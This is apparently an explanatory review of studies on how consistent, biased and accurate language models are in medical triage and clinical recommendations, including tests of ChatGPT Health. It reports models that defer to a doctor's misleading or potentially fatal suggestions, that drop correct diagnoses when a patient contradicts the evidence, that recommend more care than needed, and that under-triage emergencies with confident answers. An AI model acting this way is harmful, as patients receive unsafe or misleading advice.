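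Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. In Franc's triage data, the prompt with the steadiest answers had an accuracy of 54.4%, the second lowest of the nine, while the most accurate prompt, at 72.0%, varied more. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* used US medical licensing questions and real patients with rare diseases, and found no correlation between repeatability and diagnostic accuracy. Answers also varied less on the rare diseases than on the exam questions, so variation isn't a dependable sign that a case is hard.

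### Does asking several times help?

An obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. If each run is right with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that at least three of five are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.8, the three terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to about 94%. With p = 0.2, the total is about 6%.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
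|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | more than 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

Voting across repeated runs makes the final answer for each case more likely to be the one the model gives most often. This helps when the model is right more often than not on that case and hurts when it isn't.

A model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether asking it several times and taking the majority answer would help. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If it has an 80% chance of being right on every patient each time it is asked, a majority vote of five answers raises its accuracy to 94%. If it is always right on 80% of patients and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. GPT-4o in Workum and colleagues' test was much closer to the second case, so voting could have improved its score by only a few points. Voting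 is more useful for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers varied on 26 of the 100 questions.

For predicted risks, averaging repeated runs makes more sense than voting. If the risks that a model predicts for one patient have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average of five runs has a standard deviation of 5/√5, or about 2.2 points. If those risks follow a bell curve centered on 8% and an alarm goes off at 9%, a single run would set it off about 42% of the time, the average of five runs about 33%, and the average of 20 runs about 19%.

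Averaging repeated answers reduces only random error. The risks GPT-4 predicted in the Haifa stroke study were far too high even though each was an average of five answers.

### How many runs are enough?

Five identical answers prove less than they seem to. If each run has a chance q of giving a different answer, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still produce n identical answers at least 5% of the time is

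q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model gives the same answer five times, the chance that the next run differs could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Identical answers in a row | Upper bound on the chance that a run differs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

These bounds assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. Suzuki found differences between days, so runs from a single afternoon can miss part of the variation.

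To estimate how consistent a model is in general, a hospital can ask about many patients twice, preferably on different days, instead of asking about each patient 59 times. If the two answers disagree for 16 of 200 patients, the estimated disagreement rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 12%. The test costs little and doesn't require outcomes, so the hospital can run it before following up any patients. It should use the same service that the staff will use, because Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its full reply on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's service but on only two through Amazon's.

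## Does the answer change for reasons that should not matter clinically?

Yes, models sometimes change their answer when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter clinically, a weakness called wording sensitivity. How often this happens depends on the model and on what changes. Typing errors or an emotional tone changed the advice of GPT-4 and other models of its time in several more cases per hundred than repeating the same prompt did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled slang well. Results conflict on whether a patient's race or sex changes the answer. A doctor's wrong suggestion still misled some models tested in 2026.

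### One patient, two versions

Researchers measure wording sensitivity with a paired test. They write the same case twice with one clinically neutral difference, send both versions to the same model and count how often the decision changes. Here is an invented pair:

> Version A: Man, 58. Tightness in the chest for two hours, came on at rest. Blood pressure 148/90, heart rate 96. Takes amlodipine. Does he need to be seen today?

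> Version B: Man, 58. Tightnes in the chest for two huors, came on at rest. Blood pressure 148/90, heart rate 96. Takes amlodipine. Does he need to be seen today?

If a model answers "yes" to a prompt and "no" to the same prompt with typing errors, the errors may be the cause, but the answer might also have changed if the researcher had sent the original prompt twice. Suppose the answers to the original and the version with errors differ for 24 of 200 prompts, while the answers from two runs of the original differ for 10. The typing errors then account for about 14 changed answers, or 7 percentage points.

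The direction of the changes also matters, because it could show whether patients who type badly get less care. If 16 of the 24 went from "yes" to "no" and eight went the other way, that would be only weak evidence of bias against them, since an unstable but unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

Pairing removes a problem that affected Zhu and colleagues' fairness results, which compared different men with different women, whose illnesses also differed.

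### When the change isn't neutral

If version B described a woman, a different answer could be correct. QRISK3 has separate equations for men and women, and also uses ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation, because rates of heart disease differ between these groups. A language model that gave a man and a woman with the same record the same ten-year risk would probably be wrong about at least one of them. The argument for identical answers is stronger for treatment, since a man and a woman with the same broken leg need the same pain relief.

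A clinician therefore has to judge which differences are acceptable before anyone counts them as errors. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, swaps the patient's gender and first name and keeps the complaint, vital signs, history, medication and allergies the same. It excludes pregnancy-related cases and complaints involving the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix. These exclusions are a sensible minimum, but the audit still includes chest pain, and a patient's sex affects how likely a heart attack is. The audit also replaces some names with others from the same group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", to check whether changing the name alone changes the answer.

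Tone raises the same difficulty. "I think I've developed a rash" is less certain than "I've developed a rash", and a doctor might reasonably ask another question before acting on it.

### Typing errors, tone and gender cues

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine such edits to 61 invented cancer cases and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of the open model Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, sampling each version three times at a temperature of 0.7. They used a small Llama model to classify the replies by whether they advised managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other resource.

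The table gives the share of answers that changed, in percentage points above the changes between repeated runs, averaged over the four models.

| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
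| Typing errors in 3% of characters | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Advice on managing at home changed most, by 7 to 8 points on average. On balance, the edits led the models to recommend less care. Switches to self-care rose by 4.6 points, and switches that contradicted the doctors' own advice rose by 4.1. When the message contained extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 points higher for women than for men.

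These figures are only of historical interest for GPT-4, and three of the four models tested were not GPT-4. The same small Llama model rewrote the messages for tone and gender and classified the replies, although Gourabathina and colleagues checked its work by hand. Their extra test at temperature 0 adds little, because they write that they assumed no change between identical runs, but their table lists a 24% change for unedited messages.

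They also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases, some rewritten as conversations between a patient and a doctor. Every edit lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. It is odd that the losses were so similar, because capital letters and a swapped gender have little in common, and something else in the procedure may explain part of the drop.

The follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), added a control that the first study lacked by giving the edited cases to doctors. Ten doctors took part, and none saw two versions of the same case. The study counted the majority view of three doctors on the original version as the right answer. GPT-4o matched it on 91.7% of decisions about unedited cases, and individual doctors matched it on 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 10.1 percentage points when the cases were edited to include colourful language.

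Some of that drop may reflect real differences between the cases, because a rewrite can change the medical facts as well as the tone. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority view was the same for both versions. Averaged over four edits of tone and gender, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on these cases, with the largest loss (6.0) on whether the patient needed a visit. The doctors gained 0.8 points, but choosing cases where their majority view held steady made a result like this almost automatic. This selection is a good way to remove rewrites that changed the case, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison of how steady doctors and models are.

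The edits led to less care in the first study and to more unnecessary care in the second. The studies tested different models, and the first collected free-text replies while the second asked for three yes-or-no decisions. A hospital therefore can't correct for badly written messages by assuming they always shift the advice in the same direction.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro under stress

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested newer models on 240 cases written by senior clinicians, 40 for each of six kinds of change. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the replies, and on a sample its marks agreed well with those of two clinicians.

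For irrelevant detail, emotional language and reordered events, they scored how well the model picked out the relevant facts:

score = (share of relevant facts found × share of reported facts that are relevant) / log₁₀(tokens in the reply + 1)

For slang and contradictions, they counted how many correct answers became wrong.

| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 30–50% irrelevant detail | Score fell 2% | Score fell 9% |
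| Colloquial wording | 2 of 39 correct answers lost | 2 of 39 correct answers lost |
| Patient contradicts the findings | 9 of 33 correct answers lost | 4 of 39 correct answers lost |
| Emotional language | Score fell 39% | Score rose 40% |
| Events out of order | Score of 4.82 | Score of 4.49 |
| Different demographic details | 7 of 40 pairs differed | 4 of 40 pairs differed |

Colloquial wording led to few new errors. In one case, the patient complains at length about hair loss and a scraped knee and mentions sudden chest pain only in passing. Both models still identified the most urgent problem in 37 of the 39 cases they had got right in clinical language.

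Shen and colleagues draw more attention to the contradictions. In one case, blood tests point to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denies drinking. GPT-5 made the diagnosis in the plain version and dropped it when the denial was added. They suggest that OpenAI's training made GPT-5 too agreeable, but their results only weakly support that. GPT-5 lost nine correct answers but also corrected five of its seven wrong ones, so its total fell from 33 to 29 out of 40. Gemini had the same net loss, from 39 to 35. Chance alone would often produce a split of nine to five, and the study relied on temperature 0 to keep answers fixed instead of measuring how often they change when a case is repeated.

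A denial that contradicts the blood tests is still evidence, even if the tests should outweigh it, so this part of the study tests clinical judgement more than sensitivity to wording.

The emotional language result depends on a score that falls as replies get longer, even when they contain the same facts. If GPT-5 gave a calm patient and a frightened one the same information, but used 30 tokens for the first and 280 for the second, its score would be 39% lower for the frightened patient. The published formula also can't give a score above about 3.3, even for a reply of one token, so the researchers must have rescaled the results without saying how.

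The demographic pairs changed too many details at once. In the published example, a 45-year-old male engineer with a crushing feeling in his chest becomes a 68-year-old female cleaner who mostly complains of itchy feet and says her chest felt "a bit tight". If the model replies differently to her, the reason could be her age, sex, job or milder description.

It is also unclear which version of GPT-5 Shen and colleagues tested. They report a snapshot dated 13 January 2025, seven months before GPT-5's release, and a temperature of 0, which OpenAI doesn't let users set for GPT-5.

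### The layout of the question

A hospital that builds a tool chooses the prompt format, such as whether the case is written as prose or a list and whether the model must pick from fixed options. Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) made 355 systematic changes to physician-checked cancer cases and asked GPT-5 and two open medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B, for the cancer stage. They report that prompt format alone shifted accuracy by more than 50%. The models also gave a definite stage when the case didn't contain enough information to determine one.

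A shift that large would make the format matter more than the choice of model in many of the comparisons so far. But Modi and colleagues report it for the three models together in their abstract, so it doesn't measure GPT-5 alone. They also don't specify there whether 50% means percentage points or a relative change.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-5 is steadier than that, at least when only the role in the prompt changes. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) gave 100 gastrointestinal cancer cases to GPT-5 and asked it to answer as various specialists or as a panel of them. The roles changed its style but not the structure of its decisions. In Franc's triage test of GPT-4, switching between nine prompts affected the answers less than repeating the same prompt did.

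Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) point out that models score differently on the same triage cases depending on whether they must choose from a list or can answer freely. A high error rate on a multiple-choice test may therefore partly reflect the test's format. The effect of prompt length also varies by model. For liver cancer, *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification* found that longer prompts often helped GPT-4, o1 and o3 calculate liver function scores, but brought GPT-5.4 no consistent benefit. A team that tunes a prompt for one version may need to test it again on the next.

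### Race, sex and social position

Some early results for GPT-4 were worrying. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews work by Zack and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 wrote stereotyped patient cases and misjudged how common conditions are in different groups. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. But in another early test, Young and colleagues (a different Young) gave 40 real pain cases to GPT-4 and Gemini in every combination of race and sex, and found that neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

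Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) announced a much larger study by Omar, Soffer and colleagues. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For LGBTQIA+ patients, the excess in mental health assessments was six- to sevenfold. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients labelled as having high incomes.

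Those results mainly concern open models. An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, tested eight open models and one proprietary model. Some of the labels are also medically relevant. A homeless patient has nowhere to recover, so more urgent care can be the right decision, but it is hard to think of a clinical reason to give richer patients more scans.

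The most recent evidence on proprietary models is Young and Matthews' November 2026 audit, which tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used six acute pain cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. Each patient appeared as a man or woman of one of four races. Some prompts stated race and sex, and others gave only a name, in case explicit labels made a model less likely to show bias. They compared every other patient with a White man who had the same case and the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random draws where the service supports it.

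None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On the clinicians' cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were shown to be smaller than a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale, which is strong evidence of equal pain ratings in this task. The evidence on opioids is weaker because, in a separate part of the study on four open models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They also used a single prompt, and the three named proprietary models are small, cheap models that newer releases have overtaken.

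The choice of model affected the answer far more than the patient's identity did. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% of replies from one configuration and 93% from another, although differences in prompt format and serving software may explain some of that gap.

Triage results look less equal. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier audit of five proprietary models, which found that swapping the patient's gender changed the triage decision in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. Random variation between runs may explain the low end of that range, but probably not the high end, because Bellibatlu and colleagues found that models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when given the same prompt again. Young and Matthews also review an audit that used real patient outcomes to judge which changes were harmful. Psychiatric history, homelessness and substance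 use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance status did not. A hospital that tests a model only for effects of race and sex could therefore miss the patients at greatest risk.

### Anchoring on an earlier estimate

Anchoring occurs when an earlier judgement influences a later one more than the evidence supports. It matters for clinical prediction because a hospital may ask a model for a patient's risk several times a day and leave the previous answer in the prompt.

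Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how a previous risk estimate in the prompt affects a model's new estimate. They used MIMIC-IV records of intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator, and had the model estimate the risk of ventilation within 24 hours. They kept the current evidence the same and changed only the previous estimate, setting it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average, or about 3 points for every 10. The effect was almost the same size (24.5 points) when the outcome was the need for drugs to raise blood pressure.

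An earlier estimate can be useful if it reflects measurements missing from the new prompt, but the researchers had chosen this one themselves, so it contained no information about the patient. The average error was 59 percentage points when the number suggested the wrong outcome and 33 when it suggested the right one.

The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that could barely rank these patients, with an AUROC of 0.545. A model that learns more from the record may be less influenced by a number in the prompt. Zeng and Zhang also gave eight open models their own previous estimates, unaltered, and the average error rose in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Larger models were not consistently better. These results make anchoring a reasonable suspicion for proprietary models too, but the 26-point figure is not an estimate for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

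The closest evidence on proprietary models concerns diagnoses, not probabilities. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses on its own. It then received the same case with a doctor's list that left out the right diagnosis, and an instruction to do its own analysis. The table shows how much less often the model's list included the right diagnosis after it saw the doctor's list.

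| Model | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 1.7 to 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6 to 4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none to 0.7 |

Newer models were much less influenced by the doctor's list than GPT-4o was, and GPT-5 did better when it reasoned before answering. The cases were already published, so contamination may explain part of the improvement.

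Bad advice about what to do next affected the models more. The doctor's notes also included steps that could harm the patient, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that clinicians rated as potentially fatal. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. These percentages match 21, 7 and 3 out of 27, so there were probably few potentially fatal steps.

Warnings in the prompt had mixed results. When Zeng and Zhang told Qwen3-8B that the previous estimate might be wrong or out of date, the estimate's influence fell by 1.3 points, but the average error rose slightly. When Lopez and colleagues had the doctor express uncertainty, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered accuracy they had lost to the misleading list. Lopez and colleagues also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs.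 Across all the models, this reduced how often they repeated potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%.

Leaving out the doctor's view altogether can make a model less accurate. Every model did better when the doctor's list contained the right diagnosis, including that diagnosis 20.4 points more often on average, though some of the gain came from copying. Old risk estimates are easier to leave out. Qwen3-8B's error was 3.6 points lower when it judged the current record alone, so a hospital can ask for a fresh estimate each time and let staff compare it with the earlier ones afterwards.

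## Which errors recur in triage, admission and treatment decisions?

Language models often recommend more care than a patient needs. They also sometimes recommend seeing a doctor in a day or two when a patient's emergency is still developing, even if the explanation they give includes the danger. Both errors appear in tests from 2026 and in older ones. How often each occurs depends on the model, the case and how researchers ask for the answer.

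### Two errors with very different costs

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, which can be fatal. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than the patient needs, which wastes money, exposes patients to the risks of unnecessary tests and treatments, and crowds the emergency department. Both errors lower a model's accuracy by the same amount.

In this invented example, 100 people ask whether to go to an emergency department, and 20 of them should. In the last column, a missed emergency counts as ten times as harmful as a needless visit, the ratio used earlier for emergency referrals.

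| Adviser | Emergencies missed (of 20) | Needless visits (of 80) | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100 |
| Model B | 0 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| "Stay at home" for everyone | 20 | 0 | 80% | 200 |
| "Go now" for everyone | 0 | 80 | 20% | 80 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but A misses half of the emergencies. Under this weighting, A does more harm than sending all patients to hospital, even though that is the right decision for only 20% of them.

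Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% accuracy on 50 invented cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care. They recognised the emergencies well, but more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. The models would probably score lower among ordinary callers, few of whom have an emergency.

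### GPT-4 and real emergency notes

In the largest early test, *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) drew on 251,401 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo the history and physical examination from the first emergency doctor's note and asked whether the patient should be admitted, have imaging such as an X-ray, or receive antibiotics. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the care the patient had received.

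Each question was tested with four prompts on 10,000 visits, half with the outcome and half without. The table shows GPT-4-turbo's results with the plain question and with an instruction to recommend the step only if absolutely required.

| Decision | Plain question: sensitivity | Plain question: specificity | "Only if required": sensitivity | "Only if required": specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
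| Admission | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Imaging | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Antibiotics | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

When asked the plain question, GPT-4-turbo missed only 14 of the 5,000 patients doctors had admitted, but it also recommended admitting 3,778 of the 5,000 they had not. GPT-3.5-turbo recommended admitting 4,639 of the patients doctors had not admitted.

Williams and colleagues then compared both models with a resident physician on 1,000 visits per question, this time in their natural proportions.

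| Decision | Resident | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 83% | 43–58% | 29–53% |
| Imaging | 79% | 74% | 68–71% |
| Antibiotics | 78% | 83% | 35–43% |

On average, GPT-4-turbo was 8 percentage points less accurate than the resident, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 24 points less. GPT-4-turbo beat the resident only on antibiotics, where its accuracy was 83%. A program that never recommended antibiotics would have scored about 81%, because the published sensitivities, specificities and accuracies imply that about 19% of those patients received them. GPT-4-turbo missed between 37% and 50% of the patients who received antibiotics, depending on the prompt. A similar calculation suggests that a program that admitted nobody would have scored between 70% and 75% on admission, well above GPT-4-turbo's best result.

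Williams and colleagues conclude that both models were too cautious. That fits the results for admission and imaging, but GPT-4-turbo's main error on antibiotics was to withhold them. Doctors' actual decisions are also an imperfect standard, because they depended on free beds, patients' wishes and later test results. However, the resident was judged by the same standard and still scored 78–83%.

These figures are out of date, but later models also tended to overestimate patients' needs. The 2025 models in ClinicRealm still produced far more false alarms than missed cases, and they sometimes invented evidence or weighed risk factors poorly.

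### ChatGPT Health in January 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs.

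Ramaswamy and colleagues sent each of the 60 versions 16 times, each time in a new chat, for a total of 960 responses. They varied four details: the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether a relative or friend had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Their supplement lists the underlying model as a "thinking" version of GPT-5-mini.

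ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three doctors used published guidelines to decide which answers were right, accepting one level for half of the versions and two neighbouring levels for the rest. The table covers the 480 responses for which only one level was right.

| Right level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
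|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, each time advising a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses, mostly recommending a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department.

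All 64 emergency responses concerned either an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. A reviewer for the journal objected to relying on so few illnesses, and the team also tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 of those responses. Including them would cut the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers included.

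The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations rarely changed the answer, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer independent tests. For example, the responses did not show a racial difference in under-triage, but they are consistent with Black patients being under-triaged anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often.

The over-triage figure is also narrow because it comes from only four complaints: a sore throat, palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and rectal bleeding in a young adult. The answers were too urgent 95% of the time when the message contained only symptoms, and 34% of the time when it also included measurements. ChatGPT Health over-triaged the sore throat in 13 of 16 responses when the message included no strep test, and in none of the 16 when it included a negative one. Advising a patient to get that test is hardly an error, but the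 researchers kept "monitor at home" as the right answer for both versions.

### Naming the danger and advising a wait

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's peak flow (how fast they can breathe out) is 62% of their personal best, and carbon dioxide is starting to build up in their blood. ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but in 13 of 16 responses it advised a visit within 24–48 hours, often because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

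Something similar happened with a case of ketoacidosis in a very thirsty 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes. Given only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health advised going to the emergency department all 16 times. When it was also given blood tests that confirmed early ketoacidosis, it advised waiting in five of 16 responses, and some of its explanations described the normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring.

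This error is more worrying than failing to recognise an illness, because the explanation sounds well informed. Models other than ChatGPT Health make it too. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 invented psychiatric cases. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24–48 hours. In many of those replies, the model described a severe decline or a patient unable to keep safe, then justified the delay by the absence of suicidal intent or violence. When the models rated their confidence, they rated it high 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 missed emergencies.

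In both studies, the models seem to have treated a worsening illness as an emergency only when a textbook sign was present. Missed emergencies were still a small part of the errors in the psychiatric test, where 763 of 786 wrong answers were too urgent. All 15 chatbots overrated urgency more often than they underrated it. The cases were hard to grade, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Newer models weren't reliably better at catching emergencies. Across four same-family pairs of an older and a newer model, the share caught rose in two, fell in one and stayed the same in one.

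### A relative's opinion and the crisis banner

Some of the messages sent to ChatGPT Health mentioned that a relative or friend had played down the symptoms. This had no significant effect when only one triage level was right. When two levels were acceptable, the comment increased how often the answer differed from the one for the unaltered case, from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240).

Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. The raw counts give about 4.5. They also write that most of the shifts were toward less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, and those 40 include the eight that happened without any comment. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted, so the comments did influence the advice but rarely led to advice that the study counts as wrong.

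The results for suicidal patients are more serious. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. For a 27-year-old who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no blood tests and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. Across seven cases, including this one, each tested in two versions, the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses, and ten of the 14 versions never triggered it.

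The evidence is weak for what Ramaswamy and colleagues call a "paradoxically inverted" pattern, in which the banner appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk. It appeared in 17% of responses to patients who had a method in mind, 24% of responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% of responses to a patient with passive thoughts, the mildest group. One case accounts for the entire 24%. Ramaswamy told the journal's reviewers that no systematic relationship with severity had emerged. An erratic banner is still a problem, because users can't know when to rely on it.

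The banner is a platform feature, separate from the text the model writes. In the 27-year-old's case, the model advised care within 24–48 hours in all 32 responses, and the doctors accepted this advice. A better language model might therefore not fix this fault.

### Did the answer format create the missed emergencies?

The test messages required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information given, explain itself in at most 150 words, state its confidence, and pick one letter even if it would normally ask a question. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that this design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". OpenAI also said, according to Medical Economics, that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access so far.

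One of the journal's reviewers had raised the same objection and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy replied that a fixed choice makes scoring reproducible, and confirmed that the team had tried no other prompts. The paper argues that the true error rate is unlikely to be lower because real patients give poorer information, but its own data don't clearly support this. The model under-triaged 47% of emergencies without measurements and 56% with them, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

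Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection directly. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead. They sent the plain version of each case, without a relative's comment or an obstacle to care, in four formats.

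| Message and answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, original answer form | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The results looked worse when the models could answer freely than when they had to use a fixed format, though critics of that format might expect the opposite. An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation fixes the models' triage errors, but the current version says this isn't true in general.

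In their free answers, the models told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis that this looked like ketoacidosis, that they should check their glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and that they should go to the emergency department if the values were high or they couldn't check. Two language models then assigned each reply to one of the four levels. The scale has nothing between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so they often scored same-day advice as "within 24–48 hours". Every free answer that counted as under-triage got that score. When the same message asked for a single letter, all 12 replies chose the emergency department.

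In about 60% of the free-form answers, the advice to go to the emergency department depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% of the answers asked at least one question. One doctor reviewed 24 replies and found most of the advice safe, but disagreed with some of the triage levels marked as correct, including the emergency label for an asthma patient who can speak in full sentences. This review is too small to settle whether that label is correct.

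No experiment here let the models ask questions about these cases and get answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for an experiment in which researchers script the patient's answers in advance. *SIM-UT* (Munns and Meyer, 2026) instead uses simulated patients to compare ChatGPT, Claude and an open medical model over more than 5,000 turns of conversation in several languages. That is closer to ordinary use, but a simulated patient may not describe symptoms as a real one would.

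### Other products and later versions

OpenEvidence, the medical product from the test on hospital dilemmas, is meant for doctors and looks up medical sources before it answers. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it the same 960 messages in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study.

| Result | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
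|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Non-urgent cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Emergencies under-triaged, symptoms only | 46.9% | 25% |
| Emergencies under-triaged, with measurements | 56.2% | 0% |

A relative's comment had no detectable effect on OpenEvidence's responses. OpenEvidence declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 responses, all for mild cases described only by symptoms.

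Products with nearly the same accuracy can miss very different numbers of emergencies. In cases with only one correct triage level, OpenEvidence got about 320 of 480 responses right, counting refusals as wrong, and ChatGPT Health got 318. But OpenEvidence missed eight emergencies, while ChatGPT Health missed 33. The OpenEvidence result is based on the same two emergency illnesses, so it is weak evidence that the product is safer in general.

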